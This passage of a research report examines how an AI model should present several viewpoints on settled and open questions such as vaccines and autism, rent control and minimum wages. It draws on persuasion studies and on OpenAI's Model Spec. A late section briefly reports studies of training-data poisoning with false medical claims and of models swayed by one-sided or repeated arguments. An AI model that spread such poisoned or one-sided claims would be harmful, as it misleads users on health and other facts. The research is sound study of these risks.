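Repeating that 97 percent of climate scientists disagree with the petition does not explain what is wrong with its argument. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) compared rebuttal with two other remedies in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*. University students in Germany read about an invented disease, dysomeria, and then watched a mock television discussion in which a denier questioned the safety of a vaccine for the disease and the honesty of the health authorities. The students rated the vaccine before and after watching.

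The researchers varied whether an advocate of vaccination answered the denier or stayed silent, and whether the panel had three guests on each side or five advocates and one denier. In two of the three experiments, with 390 and 396 students, some students also read a general warning about false balance beforehand. The table gives the results of those two experiments. Each figure is the share of the variation in students' changes of view that the remedy accounts for, excluding the effects of the other remedies.

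| Remedy | Attitude to the vaccine | Intention to get it | Confidence in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An advocate answers the denier | 5.9%, 11.6% | 7.8%, 12.9% | 10.8%, 15.4% |
| Warning about false balance | 1.9%, 0.3% | 3.7%, 1.8% | 2.7%, 2.2% |
| Five advocates against one denier | 0.1%, 0.5% | under 0.1%, 0.6% | 0.4%, 0.2% |

Answering the denier worked best on every measure. The warning had a smaller effect, statistically significant in five of the six comparisons, and helped about equally whether or not an advocate answered. Outnumbering the denier had no detectable effect in either experiment.

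That last result is surprising, because Koehler had suggested that showing comments in proportion to expert opinion might correct the false impression. Viewers may not treat a panel as a sample of the field. Five to one is also much less lopsided than the real split of opinion on vaccines. And Schmid and colleagues kept the total number of arguments constant, so they tested the number of speakers but not the space each side received. They also mention an experiment by Yousif, Aboody and Keil in which a ratio of four statements to one did raise confidence in the majority view. Still, an assistant shouldn't count on readers to infer the strength of a position from the number of people it quotes.

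Persuasion researchers have studied rebuttal for much longer. They call a message two-sided if it argues for one position but mentions the case against it, with or without answering that case. Mike Allen published a meta-analysis of the experiments in 1991, and Daniel O'Keefe published another in 1999, covering 107 studies and about 20,000 participants. Both found that messages are more persuasive when they state and answer the opposing view than when they leave it out, and least persuasive when they state it without answering it. The effects are small. In O'Keefe's analysis, the average correlation with persuasion was about .08 for messages that answered the other side and −.05 for those that did not. Advertising is a partial exception, because a company can admit a drawback in its product without losing much persuasive force.

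This undermines the usual reason for ignoring a request for several viewpoints, which is to protect the reader. An assistant that leaves out the autism claim gives up the small advantage it would gain by describing the claim and explaining why it failed. O'Keefe also found that, outside advertising, readers considered a message more credible when it answered the opposing case. The falsely balanced article in Dixon and Clarke's experiments lacks this advantage because it presents the weak claim without rebutting it.

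The persuasion studies measured whether people moved toward the position the message favored, regardless of whether it was true. A skilled advocate of the claim that vaccines cause autism could also become more persuasive by stating the mainstream view and offering a plausible reply. Including a rebuttal makes an assistant's answer more accurate only if the assistant rebuts the side that is wrong.

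### Does perceived consensus change anything else?

Most of these remedies changed readers' beliefs about what experts think more than they changed readers' own views. In Cook and colleagues' first experiment, the consensus statement raised perceived consensus by more than 20 points, but its effect on people's own acceptance of human-caused warming was not statistically significant. Researchers disagree about how much this matters.

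Sander van der Linden and colleagues think perceived consensus is a "gateway belief". In their model, people who learn that scientists agree become more convinced that climate change is real, human-caused and worrying, and these beliefs then increase support for action. In their 2015 experiment with about 1,100 Americans, a consensus message raised perceived consensus by roughly 13 points, and the other beliefs moved slightly in the direction the model predicts.

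Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how group identity shapes views of science, reanalyzed the data in 2017. He directly compared people who had seen the message with the control group and found no meaningful difference in their own beliefs about climate change or their support for action. He thought the original statistical model had obscured this null result. The model showed that people who perceived more consensus also held the other beliefs more strongly, but that correlation would appear even if the message had changed only their estimate of the consensus. Kahan has also argued that people judge who counts as an expert partly by whether the person shares their group's outlook, and that a figure like 97 percent therefore does little to settle a politically charged dispute.

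Van der Linden and colleagues replied that a message can act through an intermediate belief even when its total effect is too small for one experiment to detect. They repeated the study with more than 6,000 Americans and reported small effects on the other beliefs. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants and also found that consensus messages had a small positive effect on climate attitudes. Across 43 experiments on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food, a single message raised perceived consensus by about 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the underlying fact by 0.12.

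These numbers partly support both camps. Consensus messages do shift personal belief, as van der Linden's model requires, but only about a fifth as much as they shift perceived consensus. That is much less than people might expect from the word "gateway".

The effect may be larger where politics matters less. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* (van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach, 2015), some of the 206 American adults in the study saw messages saying that 90 percent of medical scientists agree that vaccines are safe, and support for vaccines rose. But the sample was small, and participants had not read the opposing case immediately beforehand.

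PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* reports two newer experiments on the reverse process, testing whether misinformation weakens climate beliefs by lowering perceived consensus. Even people who strongly supported climate science were susceptible to the misinformation. The experiments are hard to compare because the control group read a consensus message in one and nothing about climate in the other.

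Some researchers worry that consensus messages backfire with people who dislike the conclusion, which seems possible but uncommon. Cook and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Americans who strongly favored free markets became less accepting of climate change after reading a consensus message. But they also cite work by Deryugina and Shurchkov, who found that the effects were similar across liberals, moderates and conservatives. In Cook and colleagues' own first experiment, a consensus statement narrowed the gap in perceived consensus between people with different views of the market.

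The dispute matters less for an assistant than for a public health campaign, which fails if it changes only people's estimates of what experts think. If an assistant's reply leaves a user believing that doctors are split over vaccines and autism, the user has learned something false, even if their own opinion doesn't change. An accurate picture of what experts think is worth giving for its own sake, and the experiments show that a clear sentence can provide most of it.

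### Trust and honest uncertainty

A plain verdict might still put off the distrustful user described at the start of this report, who suspects that the model is taking sides. A few experiments on COVID-19 vaccines suggest how to reduce that risk. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarizes a British trial from April 2021 in which researchers rewrote persuasive vaccine messages to inform readers instead. The new messages gave risks as well as benefits, admitted uncertainties, described the quality of the evidence and addressed likely misunderstandings in advance. These changes did not undermine trust. In the trial, "balanced" meant a full account of the evidence, not equal treatment of two claims.

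*Meta-summaries effective for improving awareness and understanding of COVID-19 vaccine safety research* reports an experiment on a similar approach, which included 863 unvaccinated people. Some read summaries of the safety research, and others read a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Summary readers were more likely to say there was more consensus than they had thought, and they rated what they had read as slightly more trustworthy. The differences were small, but these readers had already turned the vaccine down.

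A writer can admit uncertainty without suggesting that experts disagree, and the two seem to affect readers differently. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) examined 48 experiments and distinguished several kinds of uncertainty. Technical uncertainty, such as a margin of error, tended to have neutral or positive effects on readers, while disagreement among experts tended to have negative ones. In their own experiment a year earlier, with 2,247 Americans, most ways of expressing uncertainty made no significant difference, though describing experts as disagreeing had some small negative effects.

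Reporting a disagreement is therefore worthwhile despite its drawbacks on the minimum wage, where economists do disagree, but it has no benefit on vaccines and autism. Claiming too much certainty can also reduce trust. In an experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, people who had first read a confident message lost trust when they later met conflicting information, whereas first reading a message that expressed uncertainty protected against this loss. An assistant that called the wage question settled would risk losing the user's trust in the same way once the user read an economist who disagreed.

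### When the reader asked for both sides

The participants in these experiments read what the researchers gave them, whereas a user with a custom instruction has chosen to see several views and may take the weaker one as something they asked for, not as a sign that experts disagree. If selection neglect causes much of the distortion, knowing why the second view is there could help. But Koehler told his participants exactly how he had chosen the comments, and the comments still influenced them. Users can also ask follow-up questions, although someone who wrongly believes that experts are split has no particular reason to.

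Research on AI replies often examines only the text. For example, Cheon's *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) measured how three models changed their wording when a user sounded skeptical about settled science, but not what anyone believed after reading the replies.

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand measured changes in belief in experiments published in 2024. About 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, and some then discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to change their minds. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the drop was still there two months later. In a 2025 follow-up, the effect largely disappeared when the researchers told the model not to use factual evidence. These results fit the findings on rebuttal, since the model answered the reasons each person gave. But the model argued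 for only one side, whereas a user who asks for several viewpoints wants the assistant to set out the weaker case before answering it.

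## How can a model judge how lopsided the evidence is?

A weight-of-evidence statement helps only if it is right, so an assistant has to work out how strongly the evidence favors each view before writing one. It can look for counts of papers, surveys of experts, or systematic reviews and their certainty ratings. All of these can mislead, but usually for different reasons, so the assistant should compare them.

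### Counts of papers

The best-known counts are about climate change. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues rated the abstracts of 11,944 climate papers published from 1991 to 2011. Among those that took a position on the cause of recent warming, 97.1 percent accepted that humans were responsible. In 2021 Mark Lynas and colleagues repeated the count for newer papers. They drew a random sample of 3,000, dropped those that weren't about climate, and found four skeptical papers among the remaining 2,718.

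Critics pointed out that about two-thirds of Cook's abstracts took no position, so the 97 percent described a minority of the literature. Cook's team answered that researchers seldom restate what their field takes for granted. They also asked authors to rate their own full papers. Only about a third of those papers took no position, and agreement among the rest was again 97 percent. That is a good answer for climate change. On a less settled question, though, authors might take no position because they are unsure, and a count of abstracts would not separate them from authors who consider the matter settled.

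Counts are also easy to inflate. The Logic of Science's *Vaccines and autism* (2026), a long review by a pseudonymous blogger, tracks the lists of papers that opponents of vaccination circulate as proof of a link. The longest list had 124 papers in 2016, 157 in 2019 and 228 in 2026. The case for a link got weaker over the same period, because several more large studies failed to find one.

### Many sources that copy one

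A large number of sources means little if they all depend on the same one. In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received opioids. In 2017 researchers found 608 later publications that cited it. About 72 percent of them used it as evidence that addiction was rare, and 81 percent didn't mention that the patients had been in hospital.

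Suppose a report is three times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false. Five independent reports then multiply the odds in favor of the claim by 3⁵, or 243. If four of them just copied the first, the five together multiply the odds by only 3.

Most sources are somewhere between independent and identical. If the errors of every pair of sources have the same correlation ρ, then *n* sources are worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, 100 sources are worth about five independent ones. An assistant will rarely know the correlation, but it can trace citations back to see whether they lead to the same data set, press release or official.

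### Surveys of experts

Surveys avoid the problem of papers that don't state a position by asking researchers directly. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago runs the panels of economists that Koehler used in his experiments. The center regularly polls more than 80 economists in the United States and Europe, according to its *US Economic Experts Panel*, and asks how far they agree with a statement and how confident they are.

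In 2012 the American panel considered whether local limits on rent increases, in cities such as New York and San Francisco, had improved the amount and quality of affordable rental housing. PolicyEd's *What do economists think of rent control?* reports that 95 percent disagreed and 1 percent agreed, while Phelan's *81% of economists agree that rent controls are bad policy* reports that 81 percent disagreed. Both figures for disagreement are probably correct, because the higher one seems to weight each answer by the panelist's confidence and the lower one looks like a plain share of the panel. If two economists each disagree with a confidence of 9 out of 10 and a third agrees with a confidence of 2, the plain share disagreeing is 67 percent and the weighted share is 18/20, or 90 percent.

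The same thing happened in July 2024, when the panel considered President Biden's proposal to cap rent increases by large landlords at 5 percent a year. The Clark Center's *Rent Controls and One-armed Economists* reports that 72 percent of the panel, weighted by confidence, thought the cap would substantially reduce the number of apartments for rent. The landlords' association NMHC puts the figure at 62 percent, and only 7 percent disagreed by either count.

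The Clark Center uses "substantially" for an effect large enough to matter, so a panelist who expects a small loss of apartments might well disagree with the statement. An assistant that reports such a poll has to keep that word.

The panel is much less sure about minimum wages. Nearly 40 percent of its members were uncertain whether a gradual rise in the federal minimum to $15 an hour by 2020 would increase unemployment, according to Chicago Booth, the business school that houses the panel. Daron Acemoglu of MIT wrote in a comment on the Clark Center's poll page that low minimum wages do little harm to employment but that the effects probably grow at higher levels.

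A sponsored survey can produce a more decisive result. The Employment Policies Institute, which campaigns against minimum wage increases, commissioned a survey of American economists in 2015, and nearly three-quarters of those who replied opposed a $15 minimum. Free Market Alternative (2019), a blog that reproduces the survey's summary, shows that the institute supplied the list of names and that 166 of the 555 economists replied. The result may still be roughly right for the people on the list. But opposing a policy is partly a value judgment, so the survey and the Clark Center's figures can't be compared as if both measured beliefs about jobs.

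### Reviews and ratings of certainty

In a systematic review, researchers decide in advance how they will search and which studies qualify, then assess everything they find. Such a review is usually the best place for an assistant to start because the reviewers have already discounted the careless studies, though they still choose what to summarize.

Two reviews of the minimum wage literature show how much that choice can matter. David Neumark and Peter Shirley looked at the direction of each American study's preferred estimate and reported in 2022 that 79 percent pointed to job losses. Arindrajit Dube, in a 2019 review for the British government, looked at the size of the effect. The median estimate implied that when a minimum wage increase raises affected workers' pay by 10 percent, their employment falls by about 1.6 percent. The two results are compatible, because most studies can find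 losses while the typical loss is small. But a reader would probably conclude from the first review that minimum wages destroy jobs, and from the second that they mostly don't.

Many medical reviewers also use a system called GRADE to rate their certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as bias, imprecise results or conflicting results across studies, and can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect.

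GRADE measures confidence in a particular estimate, which is easy to confuse with agreement among experts. A 2021 review by Cochrane, an international network that reviews health evidence, combined two studies of about 1.2 million children and found no link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. It rated the certainty "moderate". An assistant that reported this as "experts are moderately sure" would badly understate the case. The rating is not higher partly because the studies were observational, and nobody will run a randomized trial because it would mean withholding a vaccine known to work. In FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* (2025), the psychiatry researcher David Mandell points out that there are no randomized trials of parachutes either, for the same reason. Other reviewers, using a different system, have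 rated the evidence against an MMR link as high.

### Splitting a mixed question

None of these measures works on a question that combines several others. For example, the Clark Center calls rent control one of the issues on which economists mostly agree, while The Regulatory Review's *What to Do When the Rent is Too High?* says it divides them. Part of the reason is that "Does rent control work?" combines several questions that can have different answers.

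If two people could accept every study and still answer part of the question differently, that part depends on values. Evidence can be lopsided only on the other parts, which are factual.

How rent control affects sitting tenants is a factual question. In 1994 San Francisco extended rent control to small apartment buildings built before 1980. Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian compared tenants in those buildings with tenants in similar buildings that were slightly too new to qualify. In their 2019 paper, they found that covered tenants were 10 to 20 percent more likely to stay at their address. In a 2024 review of 112 studies from many countries, Konstantin Kholodilin found that most of the relevant studies reported lower rents in controlled apartments.

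The effect on supply is also a factual question. Landlords of San Francisco buildings newly covered by rent control reduced the rental housing they offered by 15 percent, often by converting apartments for sale or redeveloping. The researchers estimated that this raised rents across the city by about 5 percent. In Kholodilin's review, about two-thirds of the studies on new construction found that rent control reduced it, which is a clear majority but far from the near-unanimity on vaccines.

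The answers also depend on the kind of rent control. A study of New Jersey towns over 40 years found that rent control's intended effects seemed minimal when compared with towns without it. NMHC quotes the study in a rebuttal to 32 economists who had defended rent regulation, as evidence that rent control fails to help tenants. The finding could equally suggest that mild rules change little in either direction, so an assistant should say which kind of rule a finding came from.

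The remaining question is whether protecting current tenants is worth the cost to landlords and future tenants, which depends on values. The Clark Center's essay calls the 5 percent cap "counterproductive", though it concedes that such measures help current renters in the short run. The same evidence might support the policy for someone who wants to keep those renters in their homes.

### Consensus declared too early, or overturned

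Even a correct report of what experts think can be wrong about the world. In February 2020, about two months after doctors identified the first cases of COVID-19, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not originate naturally. The following month, scientists wrote in a widely cited *Nature Medicine* paper that they did not believe any laboratory-based scenario was plausible. Many journalists treated the question as closed, and for some months in 2021 Facebook removed posts claiming that the virus was man-made.

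The evidence had never been strong enough for that. Nobody had found an infected animal that could have started the outbreak, and Chinese authorities had not released important early data. The *Lancet* statement did not disclose that its organizer led a group that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In May 2021, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that both explanations remained viable.

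The laboratory hypothesis has not been established either. In a survey published in 2024, 168 virologists and other specialists gave a natural origin an average probability of 77 percent and a research accident 21 percent. In 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence, while a World Health Organization panel said the available evidence leaned toward an animal origin but could not rule out a laboratory leak. An assistant in 2020 could have accurately reported that most virologists favored a natural origin. The mistake was to call a laboratory origin refuted when nobody had been able to test it properly.

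Doctors' belief that stress and acid caused stomach ulcers lasted far longer, but it also rested on weak evidence. Doctors thought bacteria could not live in the stomach partly because a 1954 study of more than 1,000 biopsies found none. The researcher used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly, and later doctors relied on the result without repeating the study. After Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed a bacterial cause, other groups could test the idea by giving patients antibiotics. In a 1993 trial, ulcers returned within a year in 8 percent of patients who received antibiotics and 86 percent of those who did not. The US National Institutes of Health endorsed antibiotic treatment in 1994.

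People who believe that vaccines cause autism sometimes cite Marshall as proof that outsiders can be right. They can be, but his hypothesis passed the tests that researchers set for it. Researchers have tested the MMR vaccine, then the preservative thimerosal, then aluminum, then the total number of vaccines, and the proposed link to autism has failed each time. So whether anyone has seriously tried to prove a consensus wrong matters much more than how old it is or how many people share it.

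### When an official body departs from the research

For years an assistant could settle the question of whether vaccines cause autism by citing the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). On November 19, 2025, the agency rewrote its page on the subject. According to FactCheck.org, the agency now says the evidence does not support its earlier statement that there is no link, because researchers have not ruled one out for the vaccines given to infants. The agency kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but added an asterisk and explained in a footnote that it had kept the heading under an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, whose vote had helped make Robert F. Kennedy Jr. health secretary.

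The research had not changed. CNS Maryland (2025) cites a 2019 Danish study that followed more than 650,000 children for a decade and found no more autism among those who were vaccinated. A newer Danish study, published four months before the rewrite, covered 1.2 million children and found no link between autism and the aluminum in vaccines. FactCheck.org explains that the CDC used just two of that paper's 15 supplementary figures and tables to cast doubt on it. The paper's secondary analyses made more than 540 comparisons, so at the usual 5 percent threshold, about 27 would look significant even if aluminum had no effect.

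The CDC is literally correct that researchers haven't tested every infant vaccine on its own for a link to autism. But they have tested the ingredients and mechanisms that people proposed, and no study can prove that an effect is exactly zero. By the CDC's new standard, almost no safety claim would be evidence-based.

How the change was made is also informative. Current and former CDC officials said the agency's career scientists had no part in it, and ACSH's *Vaccines, Autism, and a CDC That Blinked* notes that Kennedy confirmed personally ordering it. *CDC Updates Website Page to Implicate Vaccines in Autism* (Fitch, 2025) found that another page on the CDC's site still said there was no relationship. In December 2025, the World Health Organization's vaccine safety committee reviewed 31 recent studies and reaffirmed that vaccines do not cause autism.

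In July 2026 the CDC replaced the footnote about Cassidy with one saying that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026) reports that the rest of the page stayed the same, and it was still unchanged late that month. On August 10 President Trump ordered a reduction in recommended childhood vaccines. By then, according to Seitz and Armour's *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (2026), Kennedy's own research project had missed its deadline without producing evidence of a link.

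A user who reads the CDC page and then gets a flat "no" from an assistant may reasonably wonder which to believe. The assistant should mention the page, because a health agency's position is relevant, and say that it conflicts with the research and with other medical bodies. Official statements are normally good evidence because specialists have reviewed the studies behind them. If the specialists had no part in a statement, there is much less reason to trust it.

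### How a model can misjudge

Even when good evidence is available, a model can go wrong because its training data contains errors or is out of date. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Daniel Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001 percent of a model's training text with false medical claims, and the resulting model was more likely to give harmful answers. Standard medical tests didn't reveal the problem, because the model did as well on them as an unaltered one. A model that finished training before November 2025 will rely on the old CDC page unless it searches for the new one.

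A model that searches the web gets whatever the search engine ranks highly, and on a contested claim one side may have written most of the pages. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein gave models web pages with conflicting answers to disputed questions. The models relied heavily on how closely a page matched the question and largely ignored features that people look for, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. That favors a campaign page titled "Do vaccines cause autism?" over a study whose title mentions a nationwide cohort.

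More recently, Jakob Schuster and colleagues (2026) found that models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference. The first tendency would lead a model to give the CDC page too much authority, and the second leads it to treat copied claims as independent ones.

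One-sided material can also change a model's answer. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, put 30 disputed historical, political and religious questions to five models, with and without a few one-sentence arguments for one side. When asked directly for a yes or no, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b said yes to 13 percent of the questions without arguments and to 60 percent after reading a list of arguments for yes. Arguments borrowed from a different question worked less well, so the models were responding to the content and not just guessing what the user wanted. Most answers across the experiments did not become positive, and the study did not cover settled facts, on which a model may be harder to move. An assistant that has just read five pages from one side should look for the other side's best reply before grading the evidence.

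Models may also be too confident, which would make an open question look settled. In 2023 Romain Lacombe and colleagues tested models on statements from United Nations climate reports, which attach a confidence level to many of their findings. The models matched the reports' level at most 47 percent of the time and tended to overrate statements that the reports gave low or medium confidence. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee found a related fault in newer models. Their summaries of scientific papers often stated conclusions more broadly than the papers did, and were nearly five times as likely to do so as summaries written by people.

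### A scale from settled to open

A percentage would suggest more precision than these measures allow, so four grades are probably enough. An assistant should grade each factual part of a question separately.

| Grade | Signs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | Independent groups using different methods agree; researchers have tested the rival claim directly and it failed; reviews in several countries reach the same answer | Childhood vaccines do not cause autism |
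| Strong | Most good studies point the same way, but the size of the effect varies or some informed researchers dissent | Rent control reduces the supply of rental housing |
| Leaning | One answer has more support, but key evidence is missing or specialists give a rival a real chance | COVID-19 had a natural origin |
| Open | Good studies conflict, reviewers draw different lessons from the same studies, or many experts say they are uncertain | Moderate minimum wage rises cost jobs |

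A question can also be open because hardly anyone has studied it. The model should say so, since users may otherwise assume that researchers disagree about it.

When the measures disagree, the quality of the tests should count for more than the number of people or papers on each side. Headcount alone might have made the natural origin of COVID-19 look settled in the spring of 2020. But no source animal had been found and some data had not been released, which would have kept the grade at "leaning", about where it remains. When two neighboring grades both seem plausible, a model's answer can include that uncertainty and the evidence that would resolve it.

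Small changes in a question can change its grade. Acemoglu's comment suggests that job losses become more likely as the minimum wage rises, and some politicians now propose a federal minimum of up to $30 an hour. Fox News' *Economists warn $30 minimum wage could kill jobs, spike prices* reports broad skepticism among economists, though the figures come from another survey by the Employment Policies Institute. Even without that survey, "leaning toward job losses" seems a fair grade for $30, because the rise would be far larger than any that American studies have measured and would affect many more workers. For a rise of a dollar or so, the grade is still "open".

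## What do AI developers' published rules say?

Some AI developers have published rules that bear on how much of its assessment of the evidence an assistant should share when a user asks for several viewpoints. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world have begun to publish model specs, which describe how their models should behave, but that there is little independent guidance on writing them. OpenAI ranks instructions and adds worked examples, Anthropic mostly describes a character, and xAI publishes the short prompts that its Grok models receive.

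OpenAI's Model Spec comes closest to a procedure that a reader can apply to a particular instruction, but it changes often. A Japanese comparison, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), counts eight editions between May 2024 and October 29, 2026.

### The chain of command

OpenAI gives the rules in the Spec, and the instructions that come from OpenAI, developers and users during a conversation, one of five levels of authority. Quoted text, the output of tools such as web search, and the model's own earlier messages have none. When two instructions conflict, the one with more authority wins. The levels in the October 2025 edition, which the latest edition keeps, are these:

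| Level | Where its instructions come from | Who can override its defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec only | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or messages it adds to a conversation | OpenAI |
| Developer | Companies that build products on OpenAI's models, plus some defaults in the Spec | Developers, explicitly |
| User | The person using the product, plus some defaults in the Spec | Users or developers, explicitly |
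| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec | Users or developers, explicitly or implicitly |

Before answering, the model should collect every instruction that might apply. It then follows all of them except those that conflict with a higher-level instruction, those that a later message at the same level has replaced, and those that look like mistakes.

The last two rows of the table matter most for custom instructions. Context alone can override a guideline. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. A user-level default is harder to override because it requires an explicit instruction, and hints about what the user would like are not enough. A custom instruction comes from the user, so it has the authority to override the default if its wording is explicit.

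### Objectivity, perspectives and honesty

Four of OpenAI's rules are relevant to a request for many viewpoints. All four have user-level authority and are quoted here from the October 2025 edition.

OpenAI's Model Spec says the model should take an objective point of view by default. On factual questions, this means "emphasizing positions with the strongest scientific support". When a topic has several perspectives, the model should describe the significant ones fairly, give the best arguments for each, and give each one attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. On most moral questions, the model should give relevant context without taking a stance.

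The same section of the Spec warns against false neutrality. When a question has no moral ambiguity or "valid opposing perspective", the model should give a straightforward answer. If a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the model should say yes. OpenAI counts it as a violation to reply that the question is complex and has many perspectives. The model may explain that a theory has no evidence behind it, but it should not try to persuade the user.

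Under a separate rule, the model should generally agree when a user asks for a particular perspective from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. If a user wants an argument for limiting city buildings to three stories, the model should write one without objecting that the limit would restrict housing. It should also write an argument that Stalin was a good leader, though OpenAI's example reply mentions that his policies killed millions.

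OpenAI says its model should not mislead anyone, either by stating something untrue or by deliberately leaving out a fact that would greatly change what the user believes. Only an explicit instruction can override this rule. Under a companion rule on sycophancy, the facts in an answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question.

### Applying the rules to "Give me several viewpoints"

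Suppose a user's custom instruction is "Give me several viewpoints on every question and treat them fairly", and the user asks whether childhood vaccines cause autism. No higher-level rule forbids the instruction, so the model should follow it. The model should then check which defaults the instruction overrides.

A request for many viewpoints hardly conflicts with the objectivity rule, which already calls for the significant views. The user has asked for views the model might otherwise have left out but hasn't said how much attention each should get, so the default on proportion still applies.

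A model that considered only the rule against false neutrality could answer "no" and stop, because there is no valid opposing perspective on vaccines and autism. But the user has explicitly asked for more than that, so the reply has to describe the belief in a link. The rule still requires the reply to be clear about which view is right, because the user hasn't asked for less clarity. The honesty rule supports this too, because a reader who saw both views and no mention of the large studies would miss the most important information.

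A reply that follows these rules therefore describes the belief, gives the best arguments people have made for it, and says plainly that the evidence is against it. On minimum wages, the reply treats the competing views much more equally, because both the evidence and economists are divided. On rent control, it gives the finding about housing supply more attention than criticism of it, and offers context but takes no stance on whether a city should adopt the policy.

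The instruction "treat them fairly" is a poor candidate for an explicit override because it could mean either equal or proportionate treatment. In the Spec, OpenAI asks the model to "fairly describe significant views" and, in the next sentence, to allocate attention in proportion to their support, so in OpenAI's usage a fair description can be an unequal one. The user may still have meant equal treatment.

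### Applying them to "Give each side equal space and no verdict"

The user explicitly asks for equal space and no verdict, which overrides the defaults of giving proportionate attention and answering straightforwardly. The rule on presenting perspectives also supports the user's request. If these were the only rules, the model should write two sections of equal length about vaccines and autism, without a verdict.

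It is much less clear whether the user has also waived the honesty rule. On a generous reading, they have. The verdict is the information that would change their understanding, but they asked the model to leave it out, so the omission doesn't deceive them.

On a stricter reading, the user waived only the model's conclusion. They didn't ask it to hide the size of the studies or the retraction of Wakefield's paper. They probably don't know how one-sided these facts are, and people can't knowingly give up information they don't suspect exists. On this reading, the model should keep the two sections equal and add no judgment of its own, but still report what the studies found, and most readers could work out the verdict from that.

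The stricter reading seems better. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants invented government statistics for a satirical article. OpenAI explains that providing them isn't lying because the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. Someone who asks about vaccine safety can reasonably expect the truth, even if they want the answer in an unusual format. Still, the example doesn't settle the matter, because a two-sided reply could mislead even if every sentence in it were true.

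Two sentences in the Spec's overview make the result less certain. In them OpenAI sets out commitments for products that it offers directly to the public, such as ChatGPT:

- People should have easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information". A parent's question about a child's vaccines might well qualify, which would be a reason to state the answer whatever the instruction.
- Customization and personalization "should never override any principles above the 'guideline' level". The objectivity and honesty rules are both above that level. If a custom instruction counts as customization, the user can't waive either of them.

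The commitment on customization seems to contradict the section on objectivity, where OpenAI says it chose user-level authority so that users and developers could customize the model to match preferred viewpoints. Perhaps the commitment covers only changes that OpenAI itself makes for a user. Neither commitment has a level of authority, and OpenAI wrote the overview mainly for human readers, so it is hard to know how much weight a model should give the commitments.

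OpenAI's examples can also conflict with its rules. When a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, the approved reply begins "Some people believe in the tooth fairy, some people don't", and a plain no is a violation. This is sensible because a child may be listening. But the honesty rule is supposed to hold unless someone explicitly overrides it, and here context alone made the reply less forthright. A model might learn from this example that it can blur a fact whenever the truth could be unwelcome.

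The user wrote the instruction before asking about vaccines, so the model also has to decide whether it still applies. Under the Spec's general rule, earlier instructions stay in force until something replaces them, and when in doubt the model should assume that earlier context is still relevant. But under a root-level rule, the model should also respect the letter and spirit of instructions, which includes considering why someone gave them. If the purpose is unclear, the model should give an answer that works under several interpretations, state its assumptions, or ask.

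### What changed in 2026

OpenAI revised the Spec twice in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 18 edition clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for questions such as "Why do vaccines cause autism?", which assume a false claim, because listing viewpoints on the cause would confirm the mistake.

OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values in the October 29 edition. It treats faithfulness to what people intend as the foundation, and the other four are limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and taking care over the work and those it affects. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to exercise judgment in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI kept the chain of command as part of the value on human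 intent and retired most of its detailed style rules.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes objectivity as one of the stronger defaults that remain. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that preference from what they seem to want to hear. This supports the reading of "Give me several viewpoints" above. A model should not slant its answer because a user seems to want to hear that vaccines cause autism.

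The new edition covers the letter and spirit of instructions in more detail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning against two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and it can raise these, but it should not treat its forecast of the user's choice "as a decision the user has already made".

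That guidance is useful when a user asks for equal space and no verdict. The model may well predict that a parent would want to know how one-sided the vaccine evidence is. It can tell the parent that it left out a verdict because of the instruction, or offer to give one. It shouldn't silently drop the instruction on the assumption that the parent never meant it.

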